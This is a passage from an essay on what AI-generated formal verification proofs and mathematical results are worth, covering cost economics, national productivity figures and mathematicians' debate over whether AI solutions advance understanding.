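Tests of paid work leave out jobs that were too expensive for almost anyone to order. One was formal verification, which means proving that a program has some property on every possible input. Ordinary testing can't do this, because even a function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and checking a billion a second would take more than 580 years. A proof can cover all of them at once, but writing one takes rare skills. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

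In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic says that Claude sometimes found and fixed a bug before proving a property, because the program didn't have the property until the bug was fixed. One set of proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

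The RISC-V proofs cover one kind of error and inputs of limited size, which is much less than proving that a whole system behaves as intended. Most of these libraries also had no team of experts for Claude to replace. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 123 by 20 and conclude that Claude saved 2,460 person-years.

Suppose a proof would be worth a total of $100,000 to a library's users. At $200,000 per person-year, a project like seL4 costs $4 million, so nobody commissions the proof. If AI lowers the price to $10,000, users gain $90,000, not the $3.99 million difference in price. Most of that gain goes to people who would never have hired a verification expert.

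Judged only by its method, this is automation, because people already knew how to write such proofs. But for a library's users, a guarantee that nobody offered before is a new product, so a large enough fall in cost can have some of the same effects as a new capability.

### What the national figures show

None of this has yet made much difference to national productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money went on imports. These figures measure spending on AI, not the benefit of using it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large."

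The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 measures of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May, seven showed no evidence that it is. But its analysis of individual occupations found that employment trends correlated with how much people used AI for automation, though not with how much they used it for augmentation.

GDP misses a lot of what people gain from AI, however. If you settle a legal question with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, you are better off, but GDP may fall because the lawyer's fee was part of it. Cunningham calls this home production. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, equal to about half a percent of US GDP. Most of that value presumably comes from sharing existing knowledge,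 since consumers have little direct use for a new theorem or a faster way to multiply matrices.

Even valuable discoveries would be hard to see in national economic statistics. For example, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, but the saving becomes part of Google's profit, and statisticians don't record it as the value of new knowledge. A large effect would also take time to appear, because companies have to put a discovery to use first.

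### What is a solved problem worth?

Mathematicians disagree about whether solving famous problems is valuable in itself. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration on the subject. Tao (2026) also published it on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark.

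The medallists argue that a famous problem could stand for decades because nobody understood the area well enough, so a solution nearly always brought new methods. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these methods until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces the solution without that process, the solution is no longer a reliable sign that anybody understands more. The medallists also worry about students, who traditionally learn to do research by working on problems that a model may now solve first.

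Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections "will not age well." In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas about what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on results too large for one person to absorb, such as the classification of the building blocks of finite groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long. Interpreting an AI's proof might also take many people.

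That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one person must understand a whole proof. But the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part, while almost nobody understood any part of OpenAI's 372 results when it released them the following month.

AI can also help people understand mathematics better. The mathematician Matt Baker, who has used AI to prove new theorems, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that it has given him a better understanding of ideas that interest him. He says this is his experience "at this stage in my career," so it doesn't answer the medallists' worry about students. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz about trying to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She asked Astra for a sensible statement of what one part of the construction achieved,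 and it put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

Some mathematicians find it harder to come up with a theorem than to prove it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it and expected to be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of that kind and finding definitions that made it easy to state. An AI that proves existing conjectures does not do that work, though it may give people more time for it.

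A solved math problem can also be valuable to an AI company for reasons that have little to do with the theorem. Silicon Reckoner's *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics* includes the argument that these companies care about mathematics mainly because training on it improves a model's general reasoning. If so, most of the money would come from selling better models for other work, even if nobody used the proofs.

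Three days after the October release, Aaronson answered readers who had asked about practical uses. He knew of no direct use for any of the 372 results, but said that anyone who harps on this doesn't understand how mathematical progress eventually advances science and technology. He expects some of the ideas to have practical value if people come to understand them, which is partly why he agrees with the medallists that human understanding matters.

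History supports him to some extent. RSA encryption, invented in 1977, relies on a fact about prime numbers that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. Two months without an application is therefore almost no evidence that a theorem is useless. But examples like RSA are famous because the mathematics turned out to be useful, and many theorems from Fermat's time still have no use outside mathematics.

Some results are useful mainly because they show what isn't worth attempting. In November, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. It implies that quantum computers can't have an enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that this doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers, and that most specialists hadn't expected such an advantage to exist,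 but the proof may save a few researchers from looking for one.

Nearly all the AI discoveries with a measured use so far are improvements to computing, such as Google's scheduling rule and the faster code for training its models. AI could find these improvements, and their value is easy to measure, because a program can time the old version and the new one. No comparable figure exists for the theorems. Aaronson mentions that people could also leave AI to understand and apply the new ideas. That might bring practical uses much sooner than the 337 years between Fermat and RSA, but it would not give the medallists the understanding they want.
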